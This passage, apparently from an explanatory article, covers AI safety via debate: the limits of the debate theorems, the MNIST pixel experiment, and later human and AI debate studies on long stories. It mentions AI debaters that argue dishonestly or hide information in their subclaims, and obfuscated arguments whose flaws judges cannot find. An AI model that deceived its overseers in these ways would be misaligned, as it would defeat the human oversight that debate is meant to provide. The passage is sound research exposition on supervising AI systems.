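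The debate theorems can't settle the opening disagreement, which is about how difficult the whole problem is. Someone could accept every theorem and still doubt that developers will find stable arguments, train the debaters successfully and notice when either has failed. Irving's own paper with Brown-Cohen leaves other gaps. Human judges make systematic errors, and debaters might hide information in their subclaims. According to the paper, the existing sketch of a full safety case based on debate "has a lot more holes to fill".

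### Experiments with trained debaters

The theorems describe what happens if training reaches an equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that it might not. Debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then start losing to them. In their experiment, which was much simpler than a debate in words, two agents argued about which digit an image showed by revealing a few pixels to a classifier that could see nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

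Later experiments used questions about long stories that the judge could not read in full. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported an improvement with longer debates in which debaters could quote the story. Its judges gave probabilities instead of verdicts, so they could express low confidence when a debate was confusing. This resembles the tradeoff in the 2025 protocol, because an uncertain judge leaves some questions undecided to avoid being confidently wrong.

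Experiments with AI debaters have also been encouraging. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) came closer to the setting the theorems assume by training the debaters to win against copies of themselves, which also made the judge more accurate.

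These results support using debate on typical questions, but they aren't a hard test for the honest debater. A debater can often refute a false claim about a story by quoting the right passage, whereas an obfuscated argument contains an error that nobody can locate. Irving considers most of the follow-up experiments on scalable oversight too underpowered to detect that problem, and wants researchers to build datasets designed to produce it.
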